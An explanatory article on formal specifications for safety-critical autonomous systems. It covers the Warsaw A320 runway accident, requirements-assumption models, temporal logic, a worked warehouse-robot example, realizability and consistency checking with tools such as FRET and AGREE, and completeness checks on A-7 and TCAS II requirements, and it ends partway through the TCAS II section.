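# Formal Specifications for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems: What Must Be Shown Before Deployment

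## What a formal specification is and how it can fail

A formal specification states what a system must and must not do, in a language with a mathematically defined meaning. Engineers write such specifications for systems whose failure can kill people, such as flight controls, railway signals, self-driving cars and robots that work alongside people. Unlike most English sentences, a formal specification has only one meaning, and a computer can search a design for behaviour that violates it or prove that no such behaviour exists. This matters most for autonomous systems, which choose their own actions without a person approving each one, because the specification has to replace some of a driver's or pilot's judgement.

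Such a proof shows only that a design meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, a system can meet it fully and still cause a disaster. Something close to this happened at Warsaw airport in 1993.

### The Warsaw accident

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an earth embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The A320 has three ways of slowing down on a runway: ground spoilers (panels on the wings that rise and destroy lift), reverse thrust from the engines, and wheel brakes. Spoilers or reverse thrust at the wrong moment in the air could bring the aircraft down, so the designers locked both until sensors indicated a landing. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives these conditions:

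- The ground spoilers extend if the aircraft's weight compresses the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both gears turn faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers deploy only if the weight compresses both shock absorbers.
- The wheel brakes work once the wheels on both gears pass 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates. (Elsewhere in the same report the figure for the brakes is 72 knots.)

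The landing met none of these conditions for nine seconds. The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added speed as their airline's manual allowed. They came over the runway at 159 knots, when the recommended speed for their weight was 130. They expected a crosswind and banked to the right to counter it, but the wind had shifted to a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The right gear touched down 770 m along a 2,800 m runway. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 m, with the aircraft still moving over the ground at 154 knots. The spoilers and reversers stayed locked until then, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

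Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, explained why the sensors took so long to register the landing. At 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed about 59, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes. Even if the aircraft had landed with its wings level, they would not both have compressed until about four seconds after touchdown. Wheel speed could also have triggered the spoilers, but the tyres were aquaplaning on standing water and did not spin up.

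Kelly, in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, concluded that the major systems "all functioned to specification" and that the logic was undesirable in that situation. How much the logic contributed to the accident is disputed. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and the aircraft's design as an influence on them. It also found that the crew could still have abandoned the landing. In Leyman's model, the aircraft as flown needed 3,160 m from the start of the runway to stop. Removing only the braking delay reduced this to 2,745 m, just short of the runway's end. Holding the speed to 20 knots above the reference would have reduced it slightly more, to 2,700 m.

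Ladkin (1996), who had suggested early on that the requirements were at fault, also reports an objection from Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear. Leyman held that undesirable behaviour is not automatically a design fault, since no designer can allow for every departure from the aircraft's limits. That is a fair point, but by his figures the logic worked at speeds up to 23 knots above normal, while Lufthansa's manual permitted 20 and Airbus's only 15. He thought three knots too thin a margin for gusty winds. A gust could therefore take a crew that followed Lufthansa's manual above the speed at which the logic would detect the landing.

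### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

A model that the computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed in the 1990s helps to show where a formal specification can fail. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave traces the model from their first joint papers to *A reference model for requirements and specifications*, a short article they wrote with Carl and Elsa Gunter in 2000. The model first separates the machine, which engineers are building, from the environment, the part of the world where they will install it.

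A requirement is an effect that people want in the environment. An environment assumption is a claim about how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. A specification describes what the machine must do at the boundary between it and the environment, and the implementation is the software and hardware that does it. The commission's list of braking conditions describes behaviour at that boundary in ordinary English. Such a list can be put into a formal notation without becoming much harder to read. *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* does this with diagrams that are little more complex than the English original.

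With W for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the model comes down to one line:

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". If the assumptions are true and the machine meets its specification, the requirement must hold, and anyone can deduce this without knowing anything else about the world. Jackson (1997) insists on that last condition in *The meaning of requirements*, which uses E for what is called W here. If the deduction needs another fact about the environment, that fact is a missing assumption and belongs in W.

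In Jackson's lift example, the requirement is that the car stops level with the floor, but the software can only switch a motor and read a sensor. Two assumptions link these actions to the requirement: the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. So the specification can be "switch off the motor when the sensor comes on", and the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake lets the car coast for 12 inches, the software will still meet its specification, but the car will stop too high and passengers may trip on the step.

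*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) sets three conditions that a requirement must meet before it can serve as a specification. It may mention only events and states that the machine shares with the environment. It may constrain only what the machine controls. It may depend only on the past, since a machine cannot act on future events. The paper's example is a zoo turnstile, where the zoo's operator wants no more entries than payments. The software has no signal for an entry and cannot make anyone insert a coin, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock the barrier. Provided that nobody can enter without pushing the barrier or push it while it is locked, the software can meet the requirement by keeping the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins.

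The Warsaw accident fits the same pattern. Kelly paraphrases the high-level requirement as prohibiting ground deceleration unless the aircraft is on the ground. That prohibition held throughout, but people also wanted braking to be available as soon as the aircraft was down, and it wasn't. No sensor on the aircraft measures "on the ground" directly, so the designers had to use weight and wheel speed instead. For the spoilers, that substitution relies on the assumption that soon after touchdown, an aircraft either presses down hard on both main gears or spins the wheels on both. For nine seconds this was false. S held but W did not, and in that case the model gives no guarantee about R.

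### What a proof covers

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, breaks the question of whether a system will do what its customer intends into four claims:

1. What the requirements ask for is what the customer really wants.
2. The world is as the assumptions make it out to be.
3. Any machine that meets the specification will fulfil the requirements, so long as the assumptions hold.
4. The machine that engineers have actually built meets the specification, again so long as the assumptions hold.

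The third claim is W, S ⊢ R. A proof can establish the third and fourth claims because both relate one document to another, and engineers can write all the documents formally. Checking these claims is verification ("are we building the system right?"). The first two claims relate a document to what people want or how the world behaves, rather than to another document. Checking those is validation ("are we building the right system?").

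Validation needs a different kind of evidence. For the first claim, Rushby expects a record of how engineers drew the requirements out of the customer and checked them for errors and oversights, and for the second, a record of how they arrived at the assumptions and tested their accuracy. Jackson explains that proof is not enough because almost any general statement about the physical world has exceptions, and nobody can list them all in advance. Engineers build a computer keyboard so that there is no doubt whether someone hit a key, but people can argue about whether one car "hit" another in a traffic incident.

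Rushby points out that even where a proof applies, somebody must still justify trusting the software tool that produced it and show that the formal documents mean what the engineers take them to mean. For a robot or an aircraft, a proof about an implementation also relies on a mathematical description of brakes and sensors, which can be wrong about the parts on the actual vehicle.

At Warsaw the second claim failed and, if Kelly is right, the fourth held. Leyman's objection also concerns the second claim. If designers may count on pilots to land within the limits, they are making an assumption about pilots' behaviour, and someone has to check it against how crews fly in bad weather.

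No single method covers all four claims, so safety engineers collect the reasons for believing them in an assurance case, a structured argument based on evidence. By Kelly's definition, the argument should show that a system is acceptably safe "to operate in a particular context". The context matters because a change of airport, weather or operating manual can make an assumption false even if the software stays the same.

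### Stating rules about time

Most safety rules concern what happens over time, and ordinary logic, which deals in statements that are simply true or false, handles them clumsily. Temporal logic adds operators for time. Its formulas are true or false of a behaviour, that is, of the whole sequence of states through which a system passes. Three operators do most of the work:

- "always p" is true at a given moment if p holds then and at every later moment.
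- "eventually p" is true if p holds then or at some later moment.
- "within t seconds p" is true if p holds at some moment no more than t seconds later.

Textbooks often write □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", and add the time limit to ◇ as a subscript. Engineers combine the operators with the usual "and", "not" and "if … then" (→). Jackson argues that any specification a programmer can implement without further knowledge of the environment must reduce to two kinds of rule. One obliges the machine to bring about an event e no later than a time t after a condition c holds. The other forbids e at any moment when c holds. In temporal logic these become:

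always (c → within t seconds e)

always (c → not e)

The time limit makes violations observable. If a rule requires only that a robot eventually leave an aisle, no amount of watching can show that the robot has broken it, because a robot that has sat there for an hour may still leave. If the rule requires the robot to leave within ten seconds, an observer with a stopwatch can check whether it did.

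The operator "unless" is also useful, for rules with an end condition. "p unless q" is true if p holds from now until q becomes true, or for ever if q never does.

### A warehouse robot

Take a robot that carries goods along the aisles of a warehouse at 1.5 m/s. It needs 0.5 s to react to what its sensors detect, and then it brakes at 1 m/s². It has two rules:

- Rule 1: when a person is within 2 m, stop within 2 s and stay stopped until the person leaves.
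- Rule 2: when the fire alarm sounds, leave the aisle within 10 s.

In temporal logic, with "near" for a person within 2 m, the rules are:

always (near → within 2 s (stopped unless not near))

always (alarm → within 10 s outside the aisle)

Writing the first formula requires deciding whether the robot must still stop if the person steps away before the two seconds are up, which the English leaves open. In this version, the robot need not stop. The second rule assumes that the building gives the robot a way out of the aisle within 15 m, the farthest it can travel in ten seconds at 1.5 m/s.

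Rule 1 is meant to keep the robot from running into people, but the rule alone does not ensure this. A robot with very strong brakes could continue at full speed for 1.9 s, stop almost instantly, and still obey the rule after travelling about 2.9 m. The argument must therefore also include the reaction time and the braking rate. During its reaction time the robot travels 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m. Braking from speed v at rate a takes a distance of v²/2a, here 1.5²/2 = 1.125 m, and a time of v/a, here 1.5 s. The robot therefore stops in 1.875 m and 2.0 s. It meets Rule 1 with no time to spare and stops 12.5 cm short of a person who was 2 m away when the sensors detected them.

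That result depends on the floor. If water halves the braking rate to 0.5 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 2.25 m and the total rises to 3.0 m. The result also assumes that the person stands still, but people in warehouses seldom do. On a dry floor, the robot takes two seconds to stop and has only 12.5 cm to spare, so anyone moving towards it at more than about 6 cm per second will reach it before it stops.

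| Situation | Distance to stop | Time to stop | Rule 1 | Contact with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, person standing still | 1.875 m | 2.0 s | Obeyed | None |
| Wet floor, person standing still | 3.0 m | 3.5 s | Broken | Yes, with the robot at 1.0 m/s |
| Dry floor, person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s | 1.875 m | 2.0 s | Obeyed | Yes, with the robot at about 1.2 m/s |

The wet floor and the walking person make the proof fail at different points. On the wet floor, the robot cannot meet its specification because Rushby's fourth claim relied on a braking rate that the floor no longer provides. An engineer who checked the robot's log against Rule 1 would find the violation. With the walking person, the log shows no violation because the robot stopped in two seconds, as the rule requires, but it hit someone while stopping. The third claim, that the specification satisfies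 the requirement, relied on a false assumption about people.

Where engineers draw the boundary of the machine also matters. If they draw it round the whole robot, then stopping is something the machine does, and Rule 1 can pass for a specification in Jackson and Zave's sense. If they draw it round the control software, the machine controls only the command to brake, and everything from the brake pads to the floor belongs to the environment. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the second boundary makes engineers less likely to forget that stopping depends on the floor.

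### What to compare a specification with

A specification can fail even if its assumptions are true. The two rules might conflict, fail to cover a broken sensor, or require something that the robot's computer cannot calculate in time. A proof that the robot obeys its rules will not reveal all of these faults. Finding each kind of fault requires comparing the specification with a different thing.

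| Property | Compare the specification with | A question about the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The rules themselves | Can the robot obey both rules if the alarm sounds while a person is standing next to it? |
| Case completeness | The possible inputs and states | What should it do when the distance sensor returns no reading? |
| Hazard completeness | The hazards | Does any rule deal with a load falling off the robot? |
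| Semantic correctness | The authors' intent | Has a person "left" on stepping 2.1 m away, or only on walking out of the aisle? |
| Executability | The machine | Can the sensors tell a person from a pallet quickly enough to start braking in 0.5 s? |
| Safe escalation | The party receiving a handover | If the robot calls for a supervisor, is one there, and with enough time to act? |
| Deployment sufficiency | The accepted risk | Is the evidence as a whole good enough for this warehouse, with its floors and its staff? |

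## Consistency: whether any system could obey the rules

Engineers usually add rules to a specification one hazard at a time, and different people write the rules for different parts of a system. Two rules that each look sensible can then contradict each other in a situation nobody considered, and no system can obey both. A proof can hide this, because anything follows from contradictory premises. If the rules for the parts contradict each other, engineers can prove the whole system safe even though nobody could build parts that obey those rules.

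### Three checks

The environment decides some things and the system decides others. For the warehouse robot, the inputs are whether a person is near and whether the alarm is sounding, and the output is how the robot moves. Researchers use three checks for contradictions, which differ in what has to exist and what it has to cope with:

- Satisfiability: there is some sequence of inputs and some sequence of outputs with which every rule holds for ever. This is consistency in the plain sense.
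- Real-time consistency: for every finite history that has broken no rule so far, there is some continuation that never breaks one.
- Realizability: there is some system that keeps every rule for every sequence of inputs that the environment assumptions permit. It has to choose each output without knowing the later inputs.

Satisfiability is the weakest of these, because rules that pass either of the others are also satisfiable, provided that the assumptions permit some input. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) gives the example of a component that receives a whole number and must output a whole number half as large. The rule is satisfiable, since an input of 2 gives 1, but no component can obey it when the input is 3. The rule is also real-time consistent, because any history of even inputs can continue with more even inputs.

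A set of rules can also be realizable without being real-time consistent. A careless system may obey every rule until the rules allow it no further action, while a more careful one avoids that position. Engineers who want to rule out both problems therefore have to run both checks.

### The robot's two rules in conflict

Suppose the robot starts its shift at rest in the middle of an aisle, 10 m from the exit. Rule 1 (stop and wait for a person nearby) and Rule 2 (leave the aisle within ten seconds of a fire alarm) are satisfiable together because the robot can drive out if nobody is near when the alarm sounds.

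Now suppose a person is standing next to the stationary robot when the alarm sounds. At 1.5 m/s the robot needs at least 6.7 s to reach the exit. If the person is still there after 3.4 s, the robot can no longer reach the exit in time, even if the person then walks away. It has broken neither rule yet, but it will break one whatever happens next, so the rules are not real-time consistent.

The rules are also unrealizable. The robot cannot make the person leave, and it cannot get out of the aisle in the two seconds that Rule 1 allows for stopping. If the person stays for the full ten seconds, the robot must either drive off beside them or stay where it is, and either choice breaks a rule.

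Engineers can repair the rules by giving one of them priority or by adding an assumption:

| Repair | New wording | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 has priority | During an alarm, the robot must be outside the aisle once nobody has been within 2 m of it for ten seconds | The robot can block an escape route for as long as someone stays beside it |
| Rule 2 has priority | Rule 1 does not apply while the alarm is sounding | The robot drives at up to 1.5 m/s among people who are hurrying out |
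| Added assumption | When the alarm sounds, people move more than 2 m away within two seconds and stay away | The proof no longer covers an alarm in which someone faints or hesitates next to the robot |

Any one of these changes makes it possible for a robot to obey the rules. The people responsible for fire safety should choose between the two priorities, because the choice means weighing a blocked aisle against a collision. Adding the assumption looks easiest because it leaves the robot's rules unchanged, but somebody has to find out whether people move away that fast, for example by watching fire drills.

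### How a program checks realizability

Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, define realizability through what they call viable states. A state is viable if the system can go on obeying the rules from there for ever, whatever permitted inputs arrive. Write s for the current state, i for the next input and s′ for the next state. A(s, i) means that the assumptions permit the input, and G(s, i, s′) means that the rules permit the step. Then:

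Viable(s) = ∀i. A(s, i) → ∃s′. (G(s, i, s′) and Viable(s′))

A state is viable if, for every permitted input, some permitted next state is also viable. A set of rules is realizable if at least one permitted starting state is viable.

The definition of a viable state refers to itself, so a program has to find the viable states by elimination. It starts by treating every state as viable. It then deletes each state in which some permitted input leaves no legal next state among those that remain, and repeats this until a round deletes nothing. The remaining states form the largest set that fits the definition, called its greatest fixed point.

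The robot example uses one-second steps and covers the states in which the robot is standing beside a person in the middle of the aisle. The first round deletes the state with one second left before Rule 2's deadline, because the person may stay, which forces the robot to stay too. The second round deletes the state with two seconds left, which can lead only to the one just deleted. The tenth round deletes the state at the moment of the alarm, and the eleventh deletes the state before the alarm, since the alarm may sound at any time. With the added assumption, the person must be gone when eight seconds are left, so the robot can drive off and the deletions never get that far back.

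Elimination works well when there are finitely many states. Rules about speeds or flow rates involve unlimited ranges of numbers, and no algorithm can settle every such case. Gacek and colleagues therefore use an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula about numbers true. They run two checks for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. The base check covers every run of n steps that begins in a permitted starting state and obeys the rules. In each case the system must have a legal response to every permitted next input.
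2. The extend check makes the same demand of runs that begin in any state at all.

If both checks succeed for the same n, the rules are realizable. The base checks cover the early steps and the extend check covers every later one, as in a proof by induction. If a base check fails, the solver returns a run that obeys the rules for n steps and then cannot continue without breaking them, which engineers can read as a counterexample.

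This method can reject rules that a system could obey, because the base check includes runs that a careful system would avoid. Gacek and colleagues found no such false rejections in their case studies. An exact version exists, but its formulas alternate "for every" and "there is" so many times that solvers cannot handle even small cases.

To handle large sets of rules, Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, analyse realizability one group of rules at a time. Two rules belong to the same group if they constrain the same output, or if a chain of other rules links their outputs. Rules 1 and 2 both constrain the robot's movement, so they must be checked together, but a program can check a rule about the robot's warning light separately.

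When a set of fifty rules is unrealizable, engineers need to know which of them clash. Spectra, a language and set of tools for specifying reactive systems, finds these rules by computing what *Spectra* (2019) calls an unrealizable core. The program removes some rules and repeats the check. If the remaining rules are still unrealizable, it leaves the removed ones out and tries removing others, until removing any more would make the rest realizable. It can also compute a counter-strategy, a plan by which the environment forces any system to break a rule, such as having someone stand next to the robot, sound the alarm and wait.

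A set of rules can contain several unrealizable cores. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) uses the example of an arbiter, a component that grants requests from two clients. One rule requires that every request from the first client eventually be granted, another requires the same for the second client, and a third forbids all grants while a certain signal is off. If the signal stays off, the third rule conflicts with each of the other two separately. Engineers who relax only one of the first two rules still have an unrealizable set.

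Beginners quite often write specifications that no system could obey. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021) draws on 227 specifications, 40 of them unrealizable, that third-year computer science students wrote for ten Lego robots.

### From consistency to realizability

Gacek and colleagues had at first relied on a plain consistency check in AGREE, their tool for proving that a system is safe from the contracts of its components. A contract consists of assumptions about a component's inputs and guarantees about its outputs. In a graduate course, six teams of four students used the tool to specify a simple microwave oven with two components, a heating element and a display. Every team proved the three safety requirements for the whole oven, but only one team had written component contracts that anybody could implement.

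One team required the remaining cooking time to fall while the oven was cooking. It also required the time to stay the same while the keypad was enabled and nobody was pressing a button. If the keypad is enabled during cooking, no display can meet both requirements. The consistency check had passed these contracts because both can be met as long as the keypad is off.

Gacek and colleagues found the same kind of fault in two industrial-scale projects. They also noticed that engineers trying to complete a proof can change a component's requirements until nobody can build the component.

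The researchers tried the new check on 20 component models. It found eleven realizable and seven unrealizable, each in less than two seconds, and reached no answer on the other two within 1,000 seconds. They confirmed every answer by hand or by producing an implementation. Both timeouts were on models of microwave displays, and the other four display models were unrealizable, so the tool never confirmed the one sound set of contracts the students had written.

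The first industrial case was a flight control system with four redundant computers, for a NASA aircraft simulation. One component sets the gain, the factor by which the system multiplies the signals to the actuators. Under one requirement, the gain must be one if the data link between the computers has failed. Under another, it must be zero if the link reports that the component itself has failed. If a failed link sends this report, both requirements apply and no system could satisfy them. Neither the engineers who drafted the requirements nor those who formalised them had noticed the conflict.

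Gacek and colleagues propose repairing the contract by assuming that a failed link never reports the component as failed. This makes the contract realizable, but the assumption needs strong evidence because it depends on a broken part working correctly in this respect. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* describes a clash between the data-link requirement and another requirement that arises when the link has failed and a stored failure flag is also set. In that case, the people who wrote the requirements chose an order of precedence for computing the gain.

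The other industrial case was a pump that gives patients painkillers. In two of its modes, the flow must be zero. During a severe alarm, the flow must not exceed a low rate that keeps the vein open. The formal version of the alarm rule required the flow to equal that rate, so the two rules appeared to contradict each other when a severe alarm occurred in a zero-flow mode.

The pump's contract was unrealizable, but this explanation was incomplete, because a pump that never enters the two zero-flow modes obeys both rules. FRET, a NASA tool, later found eight minimal conflicts in the pump's requirements. The clash over the flow appeared only together with a third rule that forces the pump into one of those modes. Similarly, the warehouse robot could obey Rules 1 and 2 by never entering the aisle if it did not have to start its shift there.

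### Timing clashes that reviewers missed

*rt-Inconsistency* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) introduced the check for real-time consistency and tried it on requirements from car projects at Bosch. In its example, infrared lamps respond to a diagnostic request. One rule requires the lamps to come on within ten seconds of a request, and another requires them to stay off for six seconds after it. If a request lasts from second 4 to second 10, the lamps must both come on by second 14 and stay off until second 16.

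One repair is to apply the six-second ban only if there was no request in the previous ten seconds. Another is to add two rules, that each request lasts at most three seconds and that at least ten seconds pass before the next. These rules remove the clash by excluding the histories that lead to it. But if the request comes from outside the component, they are environment assumptions, and someone has to check that the rest of the car satisfies them.

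The method translates each rule into an automaton with clocks, combines the automata and searches the result for deadlocks, which are states from which time cannot pass without breaking a rule. Post and colleagues applied it to six sets of 9 to 17 requirements. Engineers had reviewed every set thoroughly, and all six were satisfiable. Three were real-time inconsistent, two were consistent, and the program ran out of memory on the largest.

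Bosch's engineers agreed that the three errors were real. Finding and repairing them took half a day to a day per set. In one set, the engineers deleted two requirements, changed five and added seven. Six sets from one company are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that a careful review and a satisfiability check can both miss it.

Testing can also miss a conflict between rules. Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, point out that programmers may implement two conflicting rules in different parts of a program that write to the same variable. The result then depends on which part runs last, and it is wrong only when the inputs change at particular moments.

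Running time is the main obstacle to using the check. One of the small Bosch sets took an hour and 16 minutes. Langenfeld and colleagues recast the problem for a program verifier, which can analyse every pair or triple of timed rules together with all the untimed ones. Analysing pairs misses any clash that needs three timed rules, but it gives engineers partial results where a complete check might give none. *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (2020) also studies partial checks and reports encouraging results from preliminary experiments.

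### FRET and the dressing robot

Realizability checks need requirements written as formulas, but most engineers write them in English. FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, lets engineers write in a restricted English called FRETISH. Each requirement has fixed fields for the circumstances in which it applies, the component, the timing and the response. *FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) explains that FRET has 160 templates for the possible combinations, which it uses to translate requirements into temporal logic, and that it provides a diagram of what each requirement means. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), FRET also translates requirements into input for the Kind 2 model checker and into runtime monitors.

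A standard test for such tools is a set of ten problems from Lockheed Martin Aeronautics. *FRET Tutorial* (Pressburger, 2022) describes one of them, an abstract autopilot that commands a safety manoeuvre when a hazard arises. FRET divides its 13 requirements into three independent groups, two of which are unrealizable. One of those two contains four separate minimal conflicts. A better solving technique cut the analysis from about 25 minutes to 0.6 seconds.

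Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, applied FRET to a robot that helps people dress. They started from an existing hazard analysis, which covered human errors at particular stages of dressing, human errors that can occur at any stage, and ways the robot can deviate from its task. To find the robot's deviations, the analysts had used the prompts omission, commission, early, late and value. A team that included three of the four researchers had already turned these hazards into 146 requirements in ordinary English.

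Two researchers translated the requirements over ten weeks. An expert on the dressing robot and an expert on FRET checked every result, and the team spent about ten hours with the robot expert on unclear wording. The team defined "timely" as 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and defined detecting collisions with "a high level of accuracy" as a probability of at least 0.9.

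The team split requirements that contained several duties and merged duplicates. For example, they wrote three requirements for the hazard of a user obstructing the robot's path, one of which matched a requirement from another stage of dressing. This left 117 distinct requirements. Of these, 82 use "immediately" or "before" as their timing, so most concern either an instant reaction or the order of two events.

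Chakraborty and colleagues then checked realizability separately in each of six categories, such as communication and safety. Two categories, with ten requirements between them, passed. The other four had groups of requirements that failed at the first moment. The researchers attribute these failures to missing assumptions about the robot's initial state and leave the repair for later. In the safety category, Kind 2 also crashed on one group and timed out on two more, so it is unknown whether those three are realizable. The communication category also contained the conflicts described next.

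The check found two conflicts, both in the communication category and both involving the same requirement:

- If a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot must confirm it immediately.
- If a spoken command is incomplete, the robot must use several channels of communication before it confirms.
- If background noise drowns out speech, it must likewise use several channels before it confirms.

If an ambiguous command is also incomplete or arrives in a noisy room, the robot cannot obey the rules, because they require it both to confirm immediately and to do something else first. The proposed fix would require the robot to use several channels before confirming, instead of confirming immediately.

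Chakraborty and colleagues ran the check again after this change but do not report the outcome or explain why they left it out. They acknowledge that they cannot say whether the change removed all the conflicts. They do not discuss how the change also weakens the requirement. A robot that never confirms an ambiguous command would satisfy the new version, although the old one required it to confirm.

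Ten of the 117 requirements include probabilities. Two of them, about incomplete speech and noise, require the robot to use several channels with a probability above 0.9. FRET can express this in a probabilistic logic, but its realizability check drops the probability and treats the response as compulsory every time. This makes the rules stricter, so the check could report conflicts that the original rules do not have, but that is unlikely to explain the conflicts involving these two requirements. If the robot must confirm as soon as the problem arises, it has no chance to use other channels first, so the probability of doing so is zero.

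Checking each category separately leaves a larger gap, because no check compared requirements across categories. A safety requirement and a communication requirement may both constrain when the robot moves or speaks. One hazard, an unclear command, led to requirements in three categories.

### How a bad set of rules can pass

Even a complete check can show only that some system could obey the rules. The A320's braking conditions were realizable, since Airbus had built an aircraft that met them, but those conditions still delayed braking at Warsaw.

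The system that could obey the rules may be useless, like the robot that never enters an aisle. NASA engineers encountered this problem in requirements for an experimental aircraft that can hover. As a test, they added a deliberate contradiction, that the aircraft must fly faster than 30 knots in hover mode, and left out the requirement that it start in that mode. The requirements passed the consistency check because an aircraft that never hovers trivially satisfies every rule about hovering. When the engineers restored the missing requirement, the check found the conflict.

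Contradictory assumptions can make inconsistent rules pass the consistency check. The definition of a viable state requires the system to respond only to inputs that the assumptions permit. If the assumptions contradict each other, they permit no input, so every state counts as viable and any set of rules with a permitted starting state passes. Engineers can detect this by checking whether the assumptions are satisfiable on their own.

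An assumption that is merely false is harder to detect. If engineers assume that nobody comes within 2 m of the warehouse robot, Rules 1 and 2 no longer conflict, and the engineers cannot discover by analyzing the formulas that people walk through the aisles every day.

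## Completeness: missing cases and missing hazards

A set of rules can be realizable and still omit dangerous situations. Checks for contradictions cannot find these omissions, because a specification with fewer rules is easier to satisfy, and one with no rules passes every such check.

Engineers use "complete" for two properties. A specification is case complete if it prescribes a response to every input and state the system can encounter. It is hazard complete if it has a requirement addressing each hazard that matters. A program can check case completeness because the specification lists the possible inputs and states, but nobody has a comparable list of everything that can go wrong in a warehouse.

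### The robot and the unknown distance

Suppose the warehouse robot's controller chooses between driving and stopping by reading d, the distance to the nearest person:

- If d is less than 2 m, stop.
- If d is 2 m or more, drive.

Write c₁, c₂, …, cₙ for the conditions on the n transitions out of one state. The specification is complete and deterministic in that state if it passes two tests:

Coverage: c₁ or c₂ or … or cₙ is true for every input.

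Disjointness: for any two different conditions, cᵢ and cⱼ are never true together.

If d is always a number, the robot's two rules pass both tests. If the engineers had written "2 m or less" and "2 m or more", the rules would fail the disjointness test at exactly 2 m, where the robot would have to both stop and drive.

A failed sensor, however, returns "unknown". That value is neither less than 2 m nor at least 2 m, so the coverage test fails and a checking program will report "d = unknown" as the missing case. Without a rule for it, the robot's behaviour depends on how a programmer happened to store the value. The robot stops if the software records a failed reading as −1, but drives on at full speed, unable to detect anyone, if the software records it as the sensor's maximum range.

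Treating "unknown" as "near" and stopping the robot completes the cases. Under the original two rules, however, a failed sensor now causes a conflict during a fire alarm even in an empty aisle, because the robot must both stay and leave. If Rule 1 has priority, the robot blocks the aisle for the whole evacuation, since it never detects ten seconds with nobody near. If Rule 2 has priority, it drives out without knowing whether anyone is near. Engineers who add a missing case therefore have to check consistency again.

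The coverage test found this gap only because somebody had listed "unknown" among the possible values of d. If the engineers had declared d to be a number, the same two rules would have passed.

### Missing cases in the A-7's requirements

*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) describes a program that runs both tests on requirements written as tables. The US Naval Research Laboratory, where the three worked, had developed the tables as part of a method called Software Cost Reduction (SCR). A condition table gives the value of one output for each mode of the system.

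Their example is a nuclear plant's safety injection system, which adds coolant to the reactor when water pressure is too low, unless the operator has overridden it. In the low-pressure row, "overridden" leads to Off and "not overridden" leads to On. If someone forgets the "not", both entries read "overridden" and the row fails both tests, because it has no response when there is no override and two conflicting responses when there is one.

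The researchers ran the program on the requirements document for the flight software of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft. Two teams, one of computer scientists and one of the engineers who maintained the software, had already reviewed the document carefully. The program still found errors, and the whole analysis took 245 seconds.

In 36 condition tables with 98 rows, it reported 19 errors. Seventeen were genuine, all of them missing cases. Nine tables specified no behaviour for the third value of a variable called Slewing, the same kind of omission as the robot's unknown distance. Four errors concerned submodes of a test that some tables left out. Three arose because a revised document increased the number of steering phase values from three to four, but some tables had not been updated. The last was a pair of conditions on range that did not cover every possibility.

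Heitmeyer and colleagues explain why the reviewers had caught overlaps in these tables but not gaps. A reviewer can spot an overlap from the table alone. To spot a gap, a reviewer has to know all the values a variable can take, and the A-7 document gave these elsewhere or left them out. The steering phases also show that a complete table can become incomplete without anyone editing it, if someone adds a value to a variable the table uses.

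The program also tested the three tables that govern mode changes, which had 700 rows in total, and reported 57 overlaps. In one, a single event could move the navigation system from its inertial mode into either of two others. The researchers had no doubt that many of the overlaps were errors, but thought a few probably were not, because some of the events might be impossible.

They did not test the mode tables for coverage, because by convention the system stays in its present mode if no row applies, which makes every such table complete by definition. The robot's engineers could make their rules pass the coverage test in the same way, by adding "otherwise, carry on as before". The rules would then give a response to every case, but the response could be wrong. For example, a moving robot whose sensor failed would keep moving.

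Even so, automating the test leaves reviewers more time for harder questions. Reviewers made such checks by hand when certifying the shutdown systems at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. Parnas, whom Heitmeyer and colleagues quote, observed that this distracted them from more difficult safety issues.

### Gaps and overlaps in TCAS II

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, monitors the aircraft around an airliner and tells the pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992), in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, describe how it got a formal specification. The original standard mixed English with pseudocode and needed six extensive revisions after 1983. In 1990 a committee from industry and government began writing a requirements document in English, while Leveson's group at the University of California,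 Irvine, wrote a formal one as an experiment. The committee adopted the formal specification and abandoned its own.

The specification, which grew to just over 400 pages, describes TCAS II as a set of states. Each transition between states has a table that gives its condition. Each row of the table is a statement such as "the other aircraft is airborne", and each column marks some of these statements true or false. The condition holds if at least one column matches the facts.

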